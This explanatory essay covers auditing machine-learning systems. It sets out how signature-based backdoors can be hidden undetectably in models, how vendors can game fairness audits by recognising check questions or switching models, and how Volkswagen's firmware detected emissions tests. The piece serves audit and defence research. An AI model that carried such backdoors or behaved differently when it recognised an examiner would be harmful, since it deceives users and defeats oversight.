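In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has set aside. But the company may have planted a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell approvals. Random tests would miss the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right change.

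If the bank can only question the model, the company can use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any model. A digital signature is a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each application for a hidden valid signature and behaves normally if there is none. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that the altered model treats differently from the original, so no feasible amount of questioning will expose the backdoor if the signatures are secure.

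For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result, that the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the examiner would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors in deep networks that no algorithm could detect, even with unlimited computing power.

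This means an examiner who has studied a model's weights and found nothing can't certify that the model has no backdoor. It isn't evidence that any vendor has planted such a backdoor.

Backdoors are easier to expose when the attacker has less control over training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. An examiner who has the weights, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor. If the training procedure could learn the rule from that many examples, the examiner can learn it by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

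Kaneko's result is more useful to a vendor worried about sabotage than to a user worried about the vendor. The proof assumes that the examiner already has examples of the trigger, but an examiner would first have to obtain them. A dishonest vendor also controls the whole training process, so it doesn't have to rely on labels. The result does not cover the 2022 backdoors, because they work through the random numbers or direct changes to the model.

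### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An examiner might be able to remove a backdoor that she can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first looking for germs.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits of the result, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of problems. To calculate 17 + 25 safely, a user can pick a random number, say 60, and ask the program for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 because counting down past 0 continues from 99. The user then asks for 77 + 65, which gives 42. This method almost never asks the program for 17 + 25 itself, so a fault planted there almost never affects the result. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating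 the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum almost every time.

The same approach protects an AI model if the true answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, for example if they are close to a weighted sum of the inputs. The examiner doesn't need to see the model's weights or assume the vendor is honest, but she has to know that the right answers follow the pattern. Nobody has shown that they do when the task is to tell fraudulent text messages from honest ones, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

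The 2022 paper considered other defences and found problems with each. Training the model a little further does not remove the signature-based backdoors. Adding random noise to the inputs helps only if the examiner knows roughly how large a change sets off the backdoor. A vendor could prove that it ran the training correctly, but it would also have to prove that its random numbers were random. This works only when the customer fixes the training procedure in advance and hires the vendor only for its computers.

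### How few answers a vendor has to change

Another weakness of questioning a system is that a vendor that recognises an examiner's questions can prepare special answers, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests and Meta reportedly did for regulators' searches of its Ad Library. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few answers such a vendor has to change.

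They consider an audit for unequal treatment of two groups, such as men and women applying for loans. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates:

d = P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 0)

If the model approves 30% of one group and 24% of the other, the gap is 0.06. Auditors like this measure because they can calculate it from the answers alone, without knowing who would have repaid a loan. The vendor passes if the absolute gap is at most an agreed tolerance ε.

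Suppose the audit contains n₁ people from one group and n₀ from the other. Changing one answer in the first group moves that group's approval rate by 1/n₁, and changing one in the second moves its rate by 1/n₀. The most that a single change can reduce the gap is therefore 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. A vendor whose true gap is d_true has to close a distance of |d_true| − ε, so the number of changes m must be at least

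m ≥ (|d_true| − ε) × n_min

rounded up to a whole number.

With 400 questions split equally between the groups, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the model approves 60 of 200 people in one group and 48 of 200 in the other. The gap is 0.06, so the vendor fails. If the vendor changes two refusals in the second group to approvals, that group's rate rises to 50 in 200, the gap falls to 0.05, and the vendor passes. Unequal groups make this easier. If the smaller group had only 40 people, one changed answer would be enough.

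### Catching the changes with check questions

An examiner can plant check questions whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she asked them earlier through the public service. If the vendor changes the answer to one of these, she has caught it. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of this as

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of answers the vendor changes, k is the number of check questions, and q is the probability that the vendor fails to recognise a check question. The vendor changes any given answer with probability m/n, so a single check question exposes it with probability qm/n and misses with probability 1 − qm/n. All k check questions miss with probability (1 − qm/n)^k, so at least one exposes the vendor with probability 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

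If the vendor changes two of 400 answers and cannot recognise any of the examiner's 20 check questions, q is 1 and the formula gives the examiner a 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of detecting the tampering. If the vendor can recognise half of the check questions, that chance falls to about 5%.

Larger gaps are much harder to hide. The figures below come from applying the formula to the same audit of 400 people in two equal groups, with perfectly hidden check questions.

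| Excess gap to hide | Answers changed | Caught with 5 checks | Caught with 20 checks | Caught with 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 11.9% | 39.7% | 71.8% |
| 0.20 | 40 | 41.0% | 87.8% | 99.5% |

The formula treats the check questions as independent draws. In a real audit they would all be different, which raises the chance of detection only from 9.5% to 9.8%. To catch two changes with 95% probability, the examiner would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 questions beforehand, which would make the audit almost unnecessary.

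### Why more questions do not help

Check questions work only because the examiner learned their answers from another source. If everything she knows comes from one interface that the vendor controls, she can't detect a vendor that cheats carefully. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. The vendor builds a second model that treats both groups equally, and uses it only to answer the examiner. The answers are consistent because they all come from the same model. An honest vendor that served this fair model to everyone would give exactly the same answers, so no test of the answers can tell the two vendors apart. Asking more questions only measures the fair model more precisely, and the public never uses that model.

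A vendor might be able to mislead an examiner even if it answers truthfully during the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied vendors that switch to another model afterwards. They assume that the new model must repeat the old answers, since the examiner could ask the same questions again. If the vendor's type of model is flexible enough to fit any data, those answers don't restrict how the new model treats people the examiner didn't ask about. No method of choosing questions then protects the examiner better than choosing them at random.

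They also calculated how far the gap could move. Among all models that agree with the recorded answers, the range of possible gaps is 2 minus the sum of the shares of the two groups that the examiner asked about. If she asked about 10% of each group, the range is 1.8, out of a possible 2. A vendor that still wants accurate predictions has less freedom. In experiments on large datasets, simple linear models left little room for such a switch, while some models built from decision trees left almost the maximum on two of the three datasets.

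Researchers have proposed several ways to give the examiner an advantage. Overlapping teams around Inria, the French computer science institute, did much of this work and tested it on public datasets with simulated vendors. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that the work also assumes the examiner is honest.

### Knowledge the vendor lacks

An examiner with her own correctly labelled examples can judge whether a vendor's answers are believable. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which she checks both whether the gap is small enough and whether the answers contain more errors than an honest, competent model would make. A vendor that changes many answers to close the gap risks making too many errors.

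The examiner must keep her examples secret. A vendor that knows them, and knows how many errors she will accept, can choose answers that pass both tests. Even secret examples are useless if their correct labels show no gap between the groups, because closing the gap in the vendor's answers then brings them closer to those labels. The method also assumes that an honest vendor's model would fall within her error limit, so she has to know how well a good model can do.

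In experiments with US census records and photographs of celebrities, vendors could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As audits grew from 100 to 5,000 examples, the gap a vendor could hide shrank to zero in only one of four cases, a model that judged whether people in photographs were smiling. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few mistakes and the examiner can set a strict limit. On a harder task, the vendor can pass off its changes as ordinary errors. Judging who will repay a loan is probably closer to the harder kind.

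### A second source of answers

The examiner can also compare what the vendor tells her with what it tells ordinary users. If a social network gives researchers a data feed that should contain exactly what users see, a single discrepancy is enough to signal a problem. More often the two sources record different things. For instance, an audit interface for a hiring tool may have a field for gender, while the public site has only the applicant's name. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, shows how to compare sources that differ in this way.

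In the simulation, the examiner guessed gender from first names and was right 94.2% of the time, so even an honest vendor would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The examiner accuses the vendor only if there are too many mismatches for wrong guesses to explain.

The simulated vendor's model predicted a high income for women at 24% of the rate for men. The audit required at least 80%, a threshold from US employment guidelines, so the vendor changed enough of the women's results on the audit interface to reach it. An examiner who used 127 of her 750 queries for comparisons had a 70% chance of detecting the changes. With about 340 comparisons, she was practically certain to detect them, but her estimate of the ratio became less precise.

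This method gets closest to what users care about because it tests the service they receive. It fails if the vendor can recognise the examiner when she poses as an ordinary user. She also has to measure the accuracy of her guesses with independent data, such as a census. A vendor that supplied the accuracy figure could set it too low, so that she would expect many mismatches and overlook those the vendor had caused.

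### Hiding the real questions

In a method described in a 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues, the vendor and the examiner agree on a long list of possible questions, and the vendor commits to an answer for each. The examiner then reads a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the vendor from learning which ones she reads. She sends her choice in encrypted form, the vendor's computer combines it with the whole table of answers, and only she can decrypt the result. With a table of one gibibyte, the exchange takes about 0.12 seconds.

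To pass, a vendor now has to adjust its answers across the whole list. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for vendors that want to hide half of their gap and pass 80% of the time. Three of their seven cases appear below, each with 50 check questions. COMPAS is a dataset about criminal defendants, and HateDay is a collection of Twitter posts.

| Data and groups | Smaller group's share | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden questions | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden questions |
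|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 34% | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card clients, by gender | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| HateDay, by language | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of changes rises fourfold, but the list is twice as long as the audit, so the share of altered answers only doubles. Even that doubling assumes a cautious vendor that removes the entire gap because it doesn't know which answers the examiner will read. In the COMPAS case, a vendor willing to fail about half the time would need to change only 78 of the 2,778 answers, which is the same share as in an ordinary audit and carries the same risk that a check question exposes it. Hidden questions therefore force the vendor to accept either more failed audits or a higher risk of detection. This is useful, but less so than the table suggests, and hidden questions barely help when one group is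 very small, as in HateDay.

The vendor also still knows the full list, so it can answer those questions fairly while treating its real users differently, and only the check questions would reveal this. Running the model on encrypted questions would remove the need for a list, and zero-knowledge proofs could prove that the answers came from one fixed model, but both require more computing and more cooperation from the vendor.

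The people on the list must also resemble the vendor's real users, or even an honest vendor may get the wrong verdict. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the incomes of Californians and then audited it with data from other US states. The model treated Californian men and women almost equally, with a true gap of 0.01, but the audits were wrong by about 0.13 on average. With a tolerance of 0.2, an examiner using data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have failed the model.

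## What outsiders find when they take the software apart

When a model runs inside a phone app, an examiner can study it on her own phone. With enough skill, she can find the model, see when it runs and read its output before the app uses it. If the model runs on the vendor's servers instead, the vendor can prepare answers for her.

### How examiners read and watch an app

An Android app is a compressed package that anyone can unpack. It contains compiled code, images and sometimes a model file, recognisable by an ending such as ".tflite". A decompiler turns the compiled code back into something like source code. Many developers make the result hard to read by running their apps through an obfuscator, which replaces meaningful names with strings like "Xb.z".

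Reading the code in this way is called static analysis. It can cover everything in the package, including routines the app never uses. To learn which routines run, the examiner needs dynamic analysis, which means watching the app while it works. She usually has to root the phone first, giving herself administrator rights that manufacturers normally withhold from owners. A tool such as Frida can then attach to the running app and report each call to a chosen function, along with its inputs and outputs.

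An examiner who combines the two can follow a photo through the code, locate the model that scores it and find what triggers that model. She can also look for data leaving the phone, ideally by capturing it just before the app encrypts it. But she sees only what happens while she is watching, on her phone and with her account.

### What Instagram and TikTok work out from a face

In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (2024), West, Thiemt and colleagues used these methods to find out what the two apps infer from users' pictures. Earlier tools searched for telltale function names and would have missed TikTok's model, which runs in low-level code and uses a file format that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, keeps private. The researchers instead changed the part of Android that carries out function calls so that it kept a log, then searched the log for typical model output, such as numbers between 0 and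 1.

The researchers found messages in TikTok containing a face count, an age and a value called "boy prob". These appeared whenever the camera was open, even with no filter on. TikTok was passing camera frames to a model and writing the results to an encrypted file on the phone. Instagram's model started when the user chose a photo for a Reel, a short video post, whether or not they posted it. It scored the photo for 512 concepts, including beards, firearms and the Taj Mahal, and the app kept the ten highest scores for further processing.

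The researchers fed pictures through the running apps rather than extracting either model. Extraction would have violated the apps' terms of service, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Popular social media apps use AI to analyze photos on your phone*. For TikTok, the researchers put a phone in front of a screen in a dark room and showed it photographs for two weeks.

The test used 44,903 photographs from FairFace, a public collection with labels for age, sex and ethnicity. For children aged two and under, the median estimate from TikTok's model was 13 years. The model generally overestimated young people's ages, and its estimates became accurate only at around 40. Its predictions of sex had the lowest confidence for Black people, and its age estimates were more accurate for young Asian people than for other young people. In 2023 TikTok's chief executive had told the US Congress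 that the company would compare the age a user gave with the videos they posted. If TikTok relied on this model to do so, it would mistake many small children for teenagers.

Almost all the differences between groups were statistically significant, but with so many photographs even small differences can be significant. West and colleagues mostly show how the scores were distributed, so a reader can't tell how many extra mistakes the software would make for each group. FairFace's ages are also guesses other people made from the photographs, and the test used faces on a screen rather than live ones. Neither problem is likely to explain a median of 13 for babies and toddlers.

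To test Instagram's facial concepts, the researchers generated artificial faces and checked most of them by hand. They measured how often a picture with a feature scored higher than a picture without it, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for eyeglasses was 94% for White men and 78% for Asian women. For "hair" it was below 50% in five of the eight groups. The model may be bad at finding hair, or Meta's engineers may have meant something narrower by the word, and outsiders can't tell which because they can't see how Meta defined it.

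Some scores had no visible connection to the picture. Pictures of Asian women scored highest for "great wall of china", although the researchers had replaced every background with plain grey.

### What people did after seeing the scores

The same research group then showed the models to users. In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people for about an hour each and let them watch the two apps score the participants' faces. Beforehand, they asked when the apps might be analysing images. Ten participants thought it happened at every stage the interviewers listed, but only one of the other eleven expected it when a user merely opens a photo.

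TikTok's model bothered people because it started with the camera and gave no sign that it was running. One man recalled using his phone in the shower. Instagram's model ran only after the user picked a photo, but nineteen participants found its hundreds of scores random, and more people preferred TikTok's model than preferred Instagram's.

Eleven participants discussed whether it mattered that the processing happened on the phone. Five said it would change their attitude and six said it would not. One sceptic said that the companies could tell him the data stayed on the phone, "but I tend to not believe that".

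Two weeks after the last interview, 17 of the 21 interviewees answered a follow-up survey, and eight said they had changed their behaviour. One had blocked TikTok's access to her camera and microphone, and others used Instagram less. Four of the eight had said in their interviews that they did not expect to change. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) also found that many users became less willing to share data with apps after seeing what models could infer from it.

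The numbers are small, and the participants reported the changes themselves. The researchers recruited through a university mailing list, and most participants had a degree. The study had no comparison group, so some people might have cut down on Instagram that summer anyway. Participants were also reacting to incomplete information, because the interviewers did not know what the scores were for and had to tell them so.

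### How many apps hold models, and how many hide them

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 with models on the device. They then tested whether the model files were encrypted by calculating each file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i, out of 256 possible values. If every value is equally common, H reaches its maximum of 8. Good encryption makes a file look random, so the researchers counted a model as encrypted if its entropy reached about 7.99. Unencrypted models typically fell between 3.5 and 7.5.

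By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models completely unprotected. Only 26% of the AI apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 66% in one of the Chinese stores.

Encryption also gave limited protection, because a phone has to decrypt a model before using it. Sun and colleagues wrote a tool that copied the decrypted model from memory, usually just before the app discarded it. The tool worked on 66% of the protected apps they tested. A later tool, DeMistify, automatically extracted models from apps and ran 82.73% of them, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025).

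Many apps contained the same encrypted models. One model, which checks that a camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. Developers often buy such models from specialist companies and use them without seeing how they work, so a vendor may know little more than an outside examiner about how a model in its own app produces its results.

*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found 1,883 models in 334 of 2,907 iPhone apps, but the researchers had searched for apps likely to contain models. Among the 2,312 top free apps alone, 190 (about 8%) had them.

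Li, Dang and colleagues (2022) ran the largest search, described in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*. Over two months, their program scanned more than seven million Android apps and identified 56,682 that used AI, either on the phone or through a cloud service. It searched for a fixed list of keywords, so it could miss apps that used AI but contained none of them.

### Using AI to find AI

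A language model can recognise names that are missing from a keyword list. In *LLMAID*, Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) extracted the names of code packages, functions, files and web addresses from each app and asked GPT-3.5 what each one was for and whether it involved AI. Among 3,819 apps whose store descriptions suggested AI features, the keyword program found AI in 603 and the language model found it in 1,366. The researchers checked 86 of the extra apps by hand and found that 83 contained AI.

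| Survey | Apps examined | Apps found to use AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Android | 46,753 | 1,468 (on the device) | 3.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, iPhone | 2,907 | 334 (on the device) | 11.5% |
| Li and colleagues, Android | 7,259,232 | 56,682 (device or cloud) | 0.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, Android apps advertising AI | 3,819 | 1,366 (device or cloud) | 35.8% |

The shares can't be read as a trend, because each team chose its apps differently and counted different things. In the last row, nearly two thirds of the apps that seemed to advertise AI showed no sign of it. The AI may run on the developers' own servers, be well hidden or not exist, and inspecting the package alone can't show which.

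The method took about eleven minutes per app, faster than a person reading decompiled code. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study appeared, and newer ones can probably do better. But the method relied on meaningful names, and in a typical app about 12% of the Java file names were obfuscated. The tools Liu and colleagues tried for recovering the original names either failed to run or gave poor results. A vendor could defeat much of this approach by scrambling every name. The method is good for deciding which apps deserve a closer look, but unlike the work on TikTok, it does not trace a photo from the camera to a score.

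### Apple's own models

These surveys cover apps, but a phone's operating system has models too. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports 320 model files on a single virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. The researchers also collected 1,137 models and related files from several versions of Apple's software, many of them copies of the same model. They could read at least some of the weights in 368 of these without breaking any encryption. They converted 155 other models into a form that standard software could run.

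One group of models sorts text messages into categories such as promotional and transactional, which includes receipts. The researchers wrote ten phishing messages, and the models labelled eight or nine of them transactional. Inserting invisible characters changed the label on 13 of 20 messages in the version for Indian English. The samples are tiny, and a label does not determine which folder a message goes to. Still, anyone with the files can repeat the test with a thousand messages, whereas nobody outside Apple could repeat the company's error test for photo scanning.

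Agyemang and colleagues studied how attackers might abuse Apple's models. They assumed that the files Apple delivers are authentic and excluded malicious insiders. A user who doubts Apple would have to investigate different questions using the same files.

### Where the trail ends

West and colleagues never learned what either social media app did with its scores, which could be used for age checks, advertising or blocking nudity. TikTok's privacy policy says the company infers users' age and gender. Instagram's allows it to use the camera feature for analytics, personalised recommendations and information it gives to advertisers. Either policy could cover the scores, but the researchers could not confidently connect its wording to the model they had found in that app.

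They also could not rule out that the scores reached a server. Jack West, a PhD student who worked on the project, told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that the team had "no evidence it was accessed or sent". That does not show that the data stayed on the phone, especially since both apps seemed to run fewer functions when Frida was attached. If the scores left the phone, inspecting it would not show how long the company kept them or who looked at them.

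TikTok's package also contained code for rating beauty and recognising facial expressions, which never ran during the study. When the researchers tried to force the app to load more models, none arrived. The code might have been left over from an old feature, intended for a future one, or active for users elsewhere.

Two phones with the same app may run different models. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained the software for running models but no models, so the apps would have to download them later. Agyemang and colleagues report that Apple delivers models in the operating system, as separate downloads, and through a system for trying out different variants. Eleven of the model files they collected were set up so that the phone could retrain them. After retraining, two phones that started with identical models could have different ones, even if Apple had sent nothing new.

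To compare her files with other people's, an examiner first has to collect theirs. Obfuscated names can also differ between devices and versions of an app, so West and colleagues had to adapt their scripts for each copy. They examined TikTok 32.1.5 and Instagram 309.1, and both companies have since released many updates.

### Locks on the software

TikTok and Instagram happened to leave these models exposed. West and colleagues report that they could not get past the protection on other parts of the apps, including the functions that download models. Both apps check for a rooted phone when a user signs in. They also use Google's Play Integrity service, which checks whether the device running an app is genuine. A rooted phone fails that test, and the researchers knew of no way around it.

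iPhones are harder still. Apple encrypts the code of apps in its store and does not give owners administrator rights. Hu and colleagues found their models among the apps' other files, without analysing the code. For the tests that required changing system files, Agyemang's team needed a jailbreak, a way of breaking Apple's restrictions.

Vendors have good reasons for these locks. Sun and colleagues estimated that a stolen model could cost its owner millions of dollars. Many of the models they extracted recognised faces, identity documents or bank cards, so criminals would want copies too. Attackers could also tamper with a model. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences, give the example of someone altering the model in a traffic-sign app so that a mark on a sign makes the app misread it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) points out that users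 can modify an app after installing it and can often get apps from unofficial stores, where the copy may differ from the developer's original.

A vendor could tell users that a model is running and what it is for, and still keep the weights secret.

Models on phones may become harder for outsiders to examine. A phone can run a model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected part of the processor meant to keep even the device's owner from reading what runs there. In 2020 this was impractical for many apps, because 54% of those with on-device models used the graphics processor, which such environments could not easily reach. Huang and colleagues still describe the available defences as partial. If these defences improve, examiners will lose some of the advantage they now have with software on their own phones.

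### What the law allows

In the United States, examiners may be legally barred from bypassing a program's protections even when they have the skill to do it. Section 1201 of the copyright law, which dates from 1998, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The law has some built-in exceptions, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years. Since 2015, a temporary exception has covered good-faith security research, and the current version runs until October 2027.

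That exemption protects the search for security flaws. A model that misjudges the ages of Black teenagers, or scores photos the user never posts, may not count as a security flaw. The exemption also does not cover distributing tools for breaking the protection, so researchers may not be free to share everything others would need to repeat their work.

In 2024 researchers asked for a further exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian refused. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, not from Section 1201, so an exemption would not have helped them.

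Terms of service are a separate obstacle, because a company can close the account of a researcher who breaks them, or sue. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research, but this policy does not bind private companies. The terms of service kept the Wisconsin team from extracting the models. Such terms restrain researchers who would publish what they found more than thieves who would sell it, since thieves are unlikely to obey them.

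Safe-harbour proposals are meant to remove that imbalance. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, asked AI companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing problems. The proposal was mainly about testing AI services from outside, but the same promises could cover taking an app apart. They would not require a company to remove its root checks or explain what a score is for.

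## Vendors' figures compared with measurements in use

Outsiders can measure the effects of some software without seeing its code. Engine software changes a car's exhaust emissions, and a hospital's warning system either flags the patients who fall ill or misses them. An examiner can compare these results with the vendor's figures, provided the system behaves normally during the measurement.

### The road tests of Volkswagen's diesels

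Before a company can sell a car in the United States, it must certify that the car meets emissions limits. The standard test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The main US test lasts about 31 minutes, covers 17.8 kilometres and follows a published schedule of speeds so that any laboratory can repeat it.

In Europe, some diesel cars had passed their laboratory tests but on the road emitted far more nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to know whether diesels sold under the stricter American rules did the same. It hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who were on the team.

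In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe fitting three diesel cars with portable instruments that analysed their exhaust on the road. The team first scanned the cars for fault codes and found none. The cars covered five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads, and one also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also took the standard test on rollers at a state laboratory, so the team could compare each car's laboratory and road results.

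The report identifies the cars only by letter. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times the limit | about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times the limit | a little over a third of the limit |
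| C | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills | not tested |

The road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less than cold ones, so the Volkswagens should have had an advantage on the road. Car B did meet the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

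### How regulators got an admission

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had two programmes for checking cars after they went on sale. Manufacturers tested used cars and reported the results, and the agency tested a few dozen cars a year itself. Neither programme found Volkswagen's defeat devices, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. The agency could have missed them even if it had tested thousands more cars on the standard schedule.

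After the university study, the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For over 18 months, Volkswagen employees answered with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

During this time Volkswagen also offered owners a software update that made the cars better at recognising a test, so that they could turn down the emission controls sooner on the road. Some exhaust parts had been failing, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in their clean mode. The company presented the update as a way to improve durability and emissions.

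Volkswagen confessed only when regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels, according to Associated Press' *VW executive* (2015). On 3 September 2015, it told the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) that the cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for something that weakens emission controls in normal driving. Two weeks later, CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* covered about 482,000 cars and credited West Virginia University's work with raising the first questions. The total later reached about 590,000, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

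The regulators then changed their tests. In a November letter to Volkswagen, CARB (2015) reported that it had driven two models with larger engines through unfamiliar speed schedules, and that both behaved like the cars Volkswagen had already admitted rigging. Later that month, the company told the EPA that all its larger American diesels since 2009 had a defeat device. An unpredictable test is much harder to cheat, but it loses some of the fairness and repeatability that led regulators to publish the schedule.

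### What the code added

The road tests had shown that the cars' emissions changed, but not why. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues found the reason by reverse engineering the firmware, the software stored in the engine's control computer. They also used design documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had traded online, which carried the copyright of Bosch, the computer's maker. The researchers could not be certain that the documents were genuine, but when they checked important parts against the firmware, the two matched.

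When the car started, the software checked whether the engine's temperatures and the air pressure were within set ranges. If they all were, as was often the case on ordinary trips, it treated the drive as a possible test and tracked how far the car had gone over time. Every official test has its own curve of distance against time, and the firmware stored upper and lower limits for up to ten of these curves. Once the car had gone outside every pair of limits, the software ruled out a test and switched to the dirtier mode. A driver on a motorway at 120 kilometres an hour covers the distance of the main US test in nine minutes instead of 31, so the software would soon have ruled that test out.

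This method worked even if the software sometimes mistook ordinary driving for a test, because the car then ran clean for longer than necessary. Volkswagen only had to avoid the opposite mistake, in which the software took a test for ordinary driving and switched the car to the dirtier mode.

The researchers wrote a program that searched firmware for comparisons of this kind. It found them in 406 of the 924 versions it could analyse, and at least one curve was active in 333 of these. The program took less than two minutes per version on average. Some versions from December 2014, when California was already investigating, also checked the steering wheel. Turning the wheel by more than 20 degrees for over a second could help rule out a test, because a car tested on rollers does not need to be steered.

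Code analysis supplied evidence of intent that exhaust measurements could not. An engineer might have an innocent reason to change an engine's settings when it is cold, but hardly one for storing the curves of official emissions tests. Bosch's documents called the function the "acoustic condition", a harmless name that a reader without the road results might have passed over. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found by hand that the software used a timer instead of curves. Their search program was not built to detect timers.

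Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not prove fraud. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke, the British, French and German governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. The carmakers claimed legal exemptions, some of which let a car reduce its emission controls in demanding conditions. The road tests disproved any claim that these cars were as clean on the road as in the laboratory, but deciding which manufacturers had broken the law required more information about the software.

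### The searches Meta expected

Volkswagen could adapt to a test that regulators had published, whereas Meta had to work out what its examiners would do. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters (2025) obtained internal documents in which Meta staff called these searches a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling fraud.

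Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. According to the documents, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the suspicious ads they found. The stated aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in the final week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not introduce the requirement.

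Meta denied that this was misleading, saying it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that staff check the library regularly because fewer scam ads there mean "fewer scam ads on the platform". He added that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year.

This case differs from Volkswagen's because the removals were real, and people in Japan could no longer see those particular ads. But regulators had relied on the searches as a sample of all the ads, and Meta's method made that sample unrepresentative. Suppose there were 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches found 500 of them. Deleting those 500 would reduce the total by only 5%, but the same searches would then find none. Stone's argument holds only if Meta removed other scam ads at a similar rate, and regulators can't tell from the search results whether it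 did.

Meta later used the method elsewhere, with keyword lists for each country meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that any ad appearing in a new search went through Meta's fraud checks again. An investigator's search could therefore remove some of the ads she was trying to count. Regulators could get a better measure by sampling ads at random, or by collecting the ads that a panel of volunteers see in their feeds.

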